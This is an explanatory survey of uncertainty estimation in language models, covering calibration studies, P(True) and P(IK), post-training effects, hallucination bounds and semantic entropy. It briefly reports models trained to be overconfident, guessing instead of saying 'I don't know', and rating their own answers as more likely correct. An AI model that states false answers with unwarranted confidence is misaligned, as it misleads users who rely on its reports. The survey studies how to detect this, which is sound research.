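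The method also assumes that when several tokens are likely, they are all good. This assumption fails for weak models. Whisper's smallest version rendered a Chinese sentence about trains and cars as "There we have it". After "There we", its dominant tokens were "are", "have" and "go", which are common in English but had nothing to do with the recording. For such models, boosting made the score worse than raw probability, and Dinh and Niehues recommend using a stronger model to score their output.

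The rule for finding the group can also fail with a strong model, because it uses the last sharp drop in probability. If the top four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.004, and the others have less, the rule groups the first three. If the token with probability 0.01 is then sampled, it scores 0.93, the sum of the group's probabilities.

Factual questions are harder for boosting. In the Sotorasib example, if the model gives the right C and the wrong D about equal probability for the last letter, both letters are dominant and each scores close to 1. Boosting would then remove the uncertainty signal that could have shown the answer was a guess, because the distribution has the same shape for two synonyms as for two conflicting facts.

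## Calibration of answer probabilities, 2020 to 2026

The probability a model gives an answer can be read as the chance that the answer is correct only if the model is well calibrated. Calibration is awkward to test on free-form answers, because the probability of one wording leaves out other wordings of the same answer. Researchers have therefore worked mostly with multiple-choice questions, where the model divides its probability among a few listed options.

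### Early question-answering models

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, a Google model trained to fill gaps in web text, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 further trained on question answering. They divided the probability of each answer option's full text by the total for all the options. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for the 3-billion-parameter versions.

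| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Multiple choice | 0.313 | 0.231 |
| UnifiedQA | Multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.095 |
| UnifiedQA | Harder multiple choice | 0.437 | 0.222 |
| UnifiedQA | Find the answer in a passage | 0.401 | 0.114 |

Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, whether or not the answer was right. For example, when asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, the model gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and the right answer, "photosynthesis", a probability of 0.00.

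Part of the miscalibration came from how the answer options were worded. For a question about a character who had practised for months for a driving test, the correct option "devoted" got a probability of 0.04, while "dedicated" would have got 0.94. For a version of UnifiedQA that already had some calibration training, adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each option reduced the ECE on the harder questions from 0.144 to 0.122. UnifiedQA with 11 billion parameters was also better calibrated than the smaller version, with an ECE of 0.067 on the easier questions compared with 0.095.

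### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues described for neural-network classifiers in 2017. It applies the temperature formula to the finished probabilities of the options:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{P(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j P(j)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. The developer chooses $T$ once, using questions with known answers, to maximize the average log-probability of the right answers. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

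Suppose a model judges statements true or false, and only 76 of the 100 judgments it makes at 0.95 confidence are right. Temperature scaling with $T = 2.5$ lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.76, which matches the accuracy. It also lowers 0.99 to 0.86 and 0.60 to 0.54.

The three values are still in the same order. With two options, the formula divides the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $T$, so the larger of two probabilities stays larger whatever $T$ is, and the AUROC doesn't change. If right and wrong judgments both had a confidence of 0.95 before scaling, they both have 0.76 afterwards, so the score still can't be used to tell them apart.

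With more than two options, temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. For example, one question might have option probabilities of 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12, and another 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01. The first question's top answer has the higher probability before scaling, but at $T = 2.5$ it falls to 0.39, while the second's falls only to 0.45.

On the harder questions, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the calibration-trained UnifiedQA from 0.144 to 0.075. It worked less well when the questions used to choose the temperature $T$ differed from the test questions. Jiang and colleagues chose 1.35 on one group of datasets, but the best value for another group was 1.13. The larger value flattened the probabilities too much, so confident answers had probabilities below their actual accuracy.

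### Lettered options and larger models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found much better calibration in Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. These base models were trained only to predict text. The prompt labelled each option with a letter, and the model had to answer with that letter. Each answer was a single token, so an option's probability was not split among different wordings.

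In this format the largest model was well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks; MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects; and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated, so a model can be well calibrated on a task it does badly at.

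The good results depended on having concrete options to compare. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Giving it twenty solved examples did not help. They then showed the model one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on this task except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

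### P(True)

The true-or-false format can also be used on answers the model has written itself, which gives a confidence score for open questions. The procedure for P(True) is:

1. Sample an answer from the model at temperature 1.
2. Write a new prompt with the question and the proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False.
3. Read the probability the model gives to option (A). This is P(True), and one minus this number can serve as an uncertainty score.

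In a second version, the prompt also lists five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas", which show the model how much its own answers vary. For the third president of the United States, the prompt might list Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each before the question about Monroe. The list clearly helped on short answers but helped less on computer programs and worked mathematics.

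Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and often close to 0.5, although the largest model's values separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding twenty examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. This may be because a model's own mistakes are necessarily answers it rates as plausible.

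Kadavath and colleagues also estimated predictive entropy from 200 sampled answers per question. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the entropy's AUROC fell as the models got larger. Larger models solved more problems but also wrote more varied correct programs, so varied answers were no longer a sign of error.

### P(IK)

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability, predicted from the question alone, that the model will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and used the share that were correct as the training target. They added a small output layer that takes the hidden state at the question's last token as input, and trained it together with the rest of the model.

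The table compares a predictor trained only on trivia with one trained on the first four tasks listed. The LAMBADA task is to predict the missing last word of a passage. Neither predictor was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
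| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained predictor ranked questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the predictor with arithmetic training, so its errors were mostly in calibration. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to nearly every question, so its ranking and Brier score were both poor. Broader training did not fully fix calibration on GSM8K, where the predictor went from underconfident to overconfident.

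P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors for two models of the same design that had learned from different text, then compared their scores on trivia questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on questions that only the second got right. The second model's average was 0.477 on questions that only it got right and 0.409 on questions that only the first got right. The scores reflect what each model can answer, but the difference of about six percentage points is small.

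The predictor's output also depended on information in the prompt. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article containing the answer preceded the question.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

Most people use models that have had post-training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, but can damage calibration. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) reprints two calibration curves that OpenAI published for GPT-4, measured on part of MMLU. The base model's curve is almost exactly on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007, which rises to 0.074 after post-training. These curves include the probabilities of all four options, which usually gives a lower ECE than counting only the model's chosen answer.

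Calibration also varies between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers were right 93% of the time when it gave them a probability of about 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers were right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Reinforcement learning damages calibration because it rewards the model differently from pretraining. Suppose answer A to a question has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. A base model is trained to maximise the log-probability of its training text, which is a proper scoring rule, so it scores best by giving A a probability of 0.7. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the answers the model produces. If a right answer earns one point and the model gives A with probability $q$, its average reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$,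 even though A is right only 70% of the time.

Training usually stops before that extreme. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* that a small update roughly multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\eta$ the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 and $\eta = 1$, five such updates raise A's probability from 0.70 to 0.95.

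Temperature scaling can reverse this sort of sharpening, but a single temperature works for every question only if training multiplied all the log-odds by about the same factor. This seems to have been roughly true of the models Kadavath and colleagues examined. They tested a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer and scores the model's answers accordingly. This version was very poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected its calibration on three test sets. They warn that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways no single temperature can fix.

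Reward models can make overconfidence worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) for the finding that reward models often give higher scores to highly confident responses, whether or not those responses are correct. A model trained on these scores learns to be overconfident.

Some comparisons separate preference training from supervised fine-tuning, which still uses log-probability because it trains the model to predict good example answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the calibration of three models over the meanings of their answers. The base Mistral 7B model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected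 answers, without a reward model.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. However, the DPO training was unusual because the rejected answer for the mathematics and trivia questions was an empty string. Those pairs therefore did not train the model to prefer a right answer to a wrong one.

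The effect is large in recent open-weight models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the ECE of the answer-letter probabilities on MMLU for six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They tested the tuned versions both with a plain prompt and with the chat template, which marks the user and assistant messages in a conversation.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
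|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but increased the ECE by 0.131, and the chat template added another 0.027. The larger tuned model was better calibrated in all three families. Each tuned model had gone through several kinds of training, so these figures cannot show which kind raised the ECE.

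### Confidence in a model's own answers

Kadavath and colleagues noted that a base model generally cannot tell its own text from someone else's. The chat template provides that information. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the tuned models the same answers either as the assistant's own message or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. P(True) averaged 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's own message. The gap was 18.1 points when the model stated a percentage and 26.8 points when it chose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

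Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the ECE of P(True) by 0.098 on average. The reduction ranged from 0.002 for Qwen3 4B to 0.252 for Gemma 3 4B, and was 0.077 in a smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The change needs no retraining, but the extra confidence had applied to both right and wrong answers, so removing it corrects the overall level of confidence more than it helps to find errors.

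The MMLU test presented each of the four options in turn as the assistant's answer, including the three wrong ones, so "own answer" there means an answer labelled as the model's own. The same effect appeared on open questions in GSM8K, where the expected calibration error of P(True) was 0.142 higher for answers shown as the assistant's.

The same experiments compare token probabilities with the confidence the model states in its text. The table shows the ECE on MMLU, averaged over the six models.

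| Confidence taken from | Base models | Tuned models, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |

These results seem to contradict a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that the confidence stated by instruction-tuned models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. The format of the test may explain part of the difference. The probabilities of the four letters cannot add up to more than 100%, but in the other three methods the model judged each option separately, so the total could be higher. When the options appeared as the assistant's answers, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. A test limited to the answer the model would have chosen would penalise stated confidence less. However, the model also judged each option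 separately for P(True), which had a lower ECE than the stated percentage in all six tuned models.

### Training that restores calibration

Changing the reward can undo much of the damage that the reward causes. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to state a confidence $p$ after its answer. The reward was one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence, which comes to $2p - p^2$ for a correct answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $a$ of being right, the expected reward is $2ap - p^2$, which is highest when $p = a$. The reward therefore favors accurate confidence as well as correct answers.

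On factual questions, the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 0.345 to 0.358. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7, which the study counted as strongly overconfident, dropped from 88.6% to 3.9%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model with the same accuracy that always reported 36% confidence would score about 0.23, so the trained confidence must also separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent. These figures don't measure how training affected the token probabilities of the answers, because the reward applied to the confidence the model wrote down.

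*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the base model's better calibration to correct a post-trained model's confidence without changing its weights. The method requires access to the base model, which many commercial providers do not offer.

### Why a calibrated model can still state falsehoods

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates an equal probability. If it has to name a date, it will be wrong 99.7% of the time. It is still perfectly calibrated, because each date is right one time in 365, which matches the probability the model gave it. A white-box score could flag the answer as probably wrong, since the chosen date's probability is only 0.003.

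Kalai and Vempala turned this idea into a lower bound on how often a base model must make things up. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch on a given day, which no rule can predict. It goes as follows:

1. Some true facts never appear in the training data. A classical estimate of how often new text will contain such a fact is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.
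2. A calibrated model gives statements roughly the probability with which they occur in real text. It must therefore reserve about that much probability for statements it has never seen.
3. Among unseen statements, plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, and the training data gives no means of telling them apart. Nearly all the reserved probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

In the simplest version, with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data,

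$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here MF is the share of facts seen once and $n$ is the number of training documents. The bound is 0.193 if MF is 0.20, $n$ is a million, the model is perfectly calibrated, and there are enough falsehoods for the third term to vanish.

The bound assumes error-free training data, at most one fact per document, an unchanging world, and text generated without a prompt. It also assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the rest. It does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about books and articles that the training data mentions many times. "Calibration" here means that the model produces statements as often as they occur in real text, which differs from being right 80% of the time at 80%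 confidence. Kalai and Vempala see GPT-4's curves as consistent with their theory, since post-training reduced both its hallucinations and its calibration, but they acknowledge that multiple-choice curves measure a different kind of calibration.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to cover prompts and the answer "I don't know". They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of classifying statements as valid or invalid. A base model can act as a classifier if it accepts every statement whose probability is above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of plausible errors. If $V$ is the set of valid statements, then without prompts

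$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the real text. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after ordinary text training, because a model that gave these statements too much probability could improve its predictions just by scaling that probability down. For birthdays the ratio $|V|/|E|$ is also small, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of them appear exactly once in the training data.

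A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because adding a few hallucination tests would not outweigh those benchmarks. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that developers generally do not measure calibration, so training for accuracy can damage it without anyone noticing.

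The incentive to guess does not by itself make the probabilities wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It should have declined, but it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Wrong answers that change between runs are confabulations, which an uncertainty score can often detect.

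## Semantic entropy, 2023 to 2025

Semantic entropy is an uncertainty score based on how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. The method adds up the probabilities of answers that make the same claim, so differences in wording do not count. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Farquhar and colleagues revised the formula and tested it on more models in a 2024 *Nature* study. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed* (2026), an overview of uncertainty methods, calls semantic entropy the foundational work among methods that group answers by entailment.

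### From answers to meanings

The method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. The total estimates how likely the model is to give that meaning.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

For a question $x$ and groups $c$, steps 3 and 4 are

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

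Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with a question about the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The three answers mean different things, so the semantic entropy equals the ordinary entropy, 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the ordinary entropy is still 0.94, because it depends only on the three probabilities. But the first two answers now mean the same thing and form one group with probability 0.9, so the semantic entropy falls to 0.33. The other 0.62 nats were uncertainty about how to phrase "Paris".

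### Grouping by entailment

Kuhn and colleagues decide whether two answers mean the same thing by testing whether each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "It is in Paris" entails "It is in France", but not the other way round, so the two answers go in different groups.

The test has to take the question into account. The word "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it makes the same claim as the full sentence. Kuhn and colleagues therefore attach the question to both answers before a separate classifier compares them. The classifier is a version of the DeBERTa model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on pairs of sentences that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither.

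The grouping algorithm takes the answers one at a time:

1. Start a group with the first answer.
2. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing group, in both directions.
3. If both directions come out as entailment, add the answer to that group. If no group matches, start a new one.
4. Repeat until no answers are left.

Grouping ten answers by meaning takes 45 comparisons, or 90 runs of the classifier, if they all differ, and nine comparisons if they all agree. The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of answers, but the classifier was much smaller than the models under test, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that one comparison takes less time than generating a single token with the main model. Most of the computation goes into generating the extra answers. In a blog post about the later study, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that about five answers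 may be enough. Later methods try to avoid generating extra answers by using the model's hidden states.

Comparing an answer with only the first member of each group is safe if sameness of meaning is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. A classifier that makes mistakes may violate this, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but saw no noticeable problem when they inspected the results.

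### Three ways to estimate the entropy

As with predictive entropy, the value has to come from a sample. The 2023 paper averages the negative log-probability over the $|C|$ groups found:

$$\text{SE}_{2023} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \log P(C_i \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues call this an unbiased estimator, meaning that its average over many repeated samples would equal the true entropy. But in the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a sample containing both meanings gives (0.11 + 2.30) / 2 = 1.20, nearly four times the true value of 0.33. The formula weights the two meanings equally, although the rare one should have a ninth of the common one's weight. The formula would give the right answer if it counted each group once for every sampled answer in it. Nine answers in the large group and one in the small group would then average to 0.33.

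In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) call the 2023 estimator improper. They argue that it requires sampling meanings directly, while a model only lets us sample answers. Sampling an answer and noting its group does sample a meaning, but the meaning's probability is unknown because it includes the probability of every wording missing from the sample. They instead estimate the probabilities of the groups first and then weight each group by its probability. In their experiments, this also improved the detection of wrong answers.

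Farquhar and colleagues made the same change in the *Nature* study. They also rescale the group probabilities to add up to one:

$$\text{SE}_{2024} = -\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \tilde{P}_i \log \tilde{P}_i, \qquad \tilde{P}_i = \frac{P(C_i \mid x)}{\sum_j P(C_j \mid x)}$$

Length normalisation made the rescaling necessary. For long answers, normalised values are much larger than the real probabilities, and they can add up to more than one. Suppose two answers in one group have normalised values of 0.85 and 0.80, and a third answer, in its own group, has 0.70. The first group's total is 1.65, which has a positive logarithm. Without rescaling, the weighted sum is −0.58, but entropy cannot be negative. After dividing by the overall total of 2.35, the groups' shares are 0.70 and 0.30, and the entropy is 0.61.

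Even after rescaling, the normalised values are not the model's real probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues concede that length normalisation has little theoretical justification. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) calls the method heuristic and reports results with and without it.

The third estimator, discrete semantic entropy, ignores the probabilities and uses the share of sampled answers in each group. If ten answers split 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is

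$$-(0.7 \log 0.7 + 0.2 \log 0.2 + 0.1 \log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

This works because sampling already draws each meaning about as often as its probability implies. The calculation needs only the text of the answers and a way to compare their meanings, so the discrete version is a black-box metric that can be used with any chatbot. However, its scores are coarse. Ten answers can be grouped into only 42 combinations of group sizes, which give at most 42 different scores, and all questions on which the ten answers agree score zero.

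The table compares the three estimators on the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, where the true entropy is 0.33. It assumes that each meaning has only one wording and a known probability, with no length normalisation.

| Estimator | Average over many samples of ten answers | Value with unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 formula | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| 2024 formula | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Discrete version | 0.27 | 0.33 |

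The 2023 formula is therefore biased, and the bias grows with the number of answers. The other two are also biased, but their error shrinks as the sample grows. No fixed number of answers would remove the bias completely, because unbiased estimators of this kind of entropy do not exist in general (*SENECA*, 2026). *Unbiased Estimators for Entropy and Class Number* (2014) gives unbiased estimators for cases where one can keep sampling until certain conditions are met.

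The 2023 formula is still in use. LM-Polygraph, a software library for uncertainty scores, offers it as one of two options in *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*. Two papers that report "semantic entropy" may therefore have calculated different quantities.

### What ten answers miss

Estimates from a small sample are too low mainly because rare meanings do not appear in it. In the 0.9 and 0.1 example, there is a 35% chance that all ten answers give the common meaning, in which case the score is zero.

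In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the shortfall on five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They used the probability-based semantic entropy of 100 answers as a stand-in for the true value. Discrete semantic entropy with ten answers was too low on average, and the error was largest on questions with several acceptable answers. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, the mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04, a typical error of 1.3 to 1.4 nats on a score that can reach at most 2.30 with ten answers.

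McCabe and colleagues borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. It uses the number of meanings that occur exactly once to estimate how much the sample is missing. In the 7, 2 and 1 split, one answer in ten has a meaning that no other answer shares, so the sample covers an estimated 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 of the distribution. An established correction multiplies the three shares by 0.9 and gives extra weight to the rare ones, which raises the entropy from 0.80 to 1.00. McCabe and colleagues' own variant had a lower error than the uncorrected discrete version for every model and dataset, although its error on BioASQ was still about 0.8 to 0.9 nats.

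Correcting the underestimate can change how answers are ranked because its size varies between questions. When McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven scores by how well they detected wrong answers, the corrected entropy came fourth or fifth, while the uncorrected discrete version ranked between seventh and eleventh.

The probability-based version was in the same low band as the discrete one. The two gave almost identical group probabilities in nearly every test, consistent with Farquhar and colleagues' finding that they perform about equally well. Token probabilities helped mainly when the sample included a very rare meaning, since they show that it is rare. For most questions, access to the model's probabilities adds little once ten answers are available.

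### The first experiments, on OPT

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of openly available base models, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which has trivia questions that the model must answer from memory, and CoQA, which has conversational questions about a passage in the prompt. They counted an answer as correct if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. In samples checked by humans, this rule agreed with the human marking on 96% of TriviaQA answers and 89% of CoQA answers.

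The table shows results for the largest model. The last two rows give the average number of different meanings among ten answers.

| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC, length-normalised predictive entropy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, number of different meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Meanings per question, answered correctly | 1.89 | 1.27 |
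| Meanings per question, answered wrongly | 3.89 | 1.77 |

The model gave about twice as many different meanings on the trivia questions it got wrong as on those it got right. Counting meanings was almost as good as semantic entropy on TriviaQA but clearly worse on CoQA. Semantic entropy's advantage over length-normalised entropy was small, at 0.03 and 0.01. Many answers were a word or a short phrase, which leaves less room for paraphrase than a full sentence, so grouping answers by meaning had less to correct. The advantage grew with model size and with the number of sampled answers, though the scores hardly improved beyond ten answers.

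The sampling temperature had a larger effect. Answers sampled at a low temperature are too alike to reveal uncertainty, while many sampled at a high temperature are wrong or meaningless. A temperature of 0.5 gave the best AUROC on both datasets. At 1.5, many CoQA answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. The entailment classifier classified only 61% of pairs correctly, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures, and length-normalised entropy did better than semantic entropy.

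Farquhar and colleagues later reported that the method was not especially sensitive to the sampling settings. They sampled at temperature 1 but used nucleus and top-k sampling to exclude unlikely tokens, which may have prevented the nonsense that caused problems in the earlier experiment.

### The *Nature* study

Farquhar and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models from 2023: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. The models answered in full sentences. Some datasets supply a passage containing the answer, but the researchers left it out because the models made too few mistakes with it. They used GPT-3.5 instead of DeBERTa to judge entailment.

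The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 pairs of dataset and model.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with up to 20 solved examples | 0.698 |
| Length-normalised predictive entropy ("naive entropy") | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Embedding regression is a simple classifier that predicts from the model's final hidden state whether the answer will be right. It must be trained on questions with known answers, and it did worse when those questions came from different datasets than the test questions. Semantic entropy needs no such training, and its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage might be smaller on later models.

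Semantic entropy's score of 0.79 means it still puts about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order. Its lead of 0.10 over predictive entropy is much larger than in the OPT experiments. Full sentences can be worded in more ways, which probably explains part of the difference, but the models, temperature, formula and entailment judge also changed.

Semantic entropy did not keep this lead in McCabe and colleagues' tests on newer small models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Predictive entropy ranked third or fourth of the eleven scores, ahead of both standard versions of semantic entropy. The ranking does not show how large the differences in AUROC were, and the question sets only partly overlap with those of the *Nature* study. Still, it is not safe to assume that grouping by meaning always improves on predictive entropy.

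The score is meant to detect confabulations. Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, so the score misses errors that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues write that other methods are needed for false beliefs learned from the training data, faulty reasoning, training that does not carry over to a new situation, and deliberate deception.

The test counted all wrong answers, including those the model repeated, so Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the score detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a large share of all errors, because semantic entropy outperformed embedding regression, which could in principle learn to detect any kind of error. This second inference is weaker, because the regression had only 400 training examples per dataset and used a single hidden state, so it may simply have been a poor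 detector.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

A paragraph makes many claims, and two paragraphs rarely agree on all of them. Sampling each sentence again doesn't help, because the new sentence may be about something else, such as the person's family instead of their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The procedure was:

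1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim would answer.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The discrete semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim gives a score for each question.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

The original claim is included so that the score rises if GPT-4's new answers agree with each other but not with what it first wrote. If more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown", the question gets the maximum score.

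Human checkers found 45 of the 150 claims in the biographies to be wrong. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than either asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True) adapted to the task. But P(True) was slightly better once the system rejected more than about a fifth of the claims.

The method takes a lot of computation because it generates 18 new answers for every claim, and most of its mistakes came from questions that did not address the main point of the claim. The test is also small, with 45 errors from at most 21 biographies. Errors about the same person may be related, so the comparison provides less evidence than 150 independent claims would.

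### When the grouping goes wrong

Strict two-way entailment separates answers that differ only in how much detail they give. Llama 2 Chat 70B, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes said 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm put them in separate groups. Two answers with the full date and one with only the year give a discrete entropy of 0.64, although the answers don't conflict. Predictive entropy was correctly low, because the sentences were nearly identical. Farquhar and colleagues include this case as a failure of their method and point out that whether the day matters depends on why someone is asking.

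A looser rule fixes this example but can group answers that contradict each other. In the biography test, two answers counted as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" match. Suppose a third answer is "5 May 1998". If "1998" comes first, both dates match it and all three answers form one group. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "5 May 1998" gets its own group.

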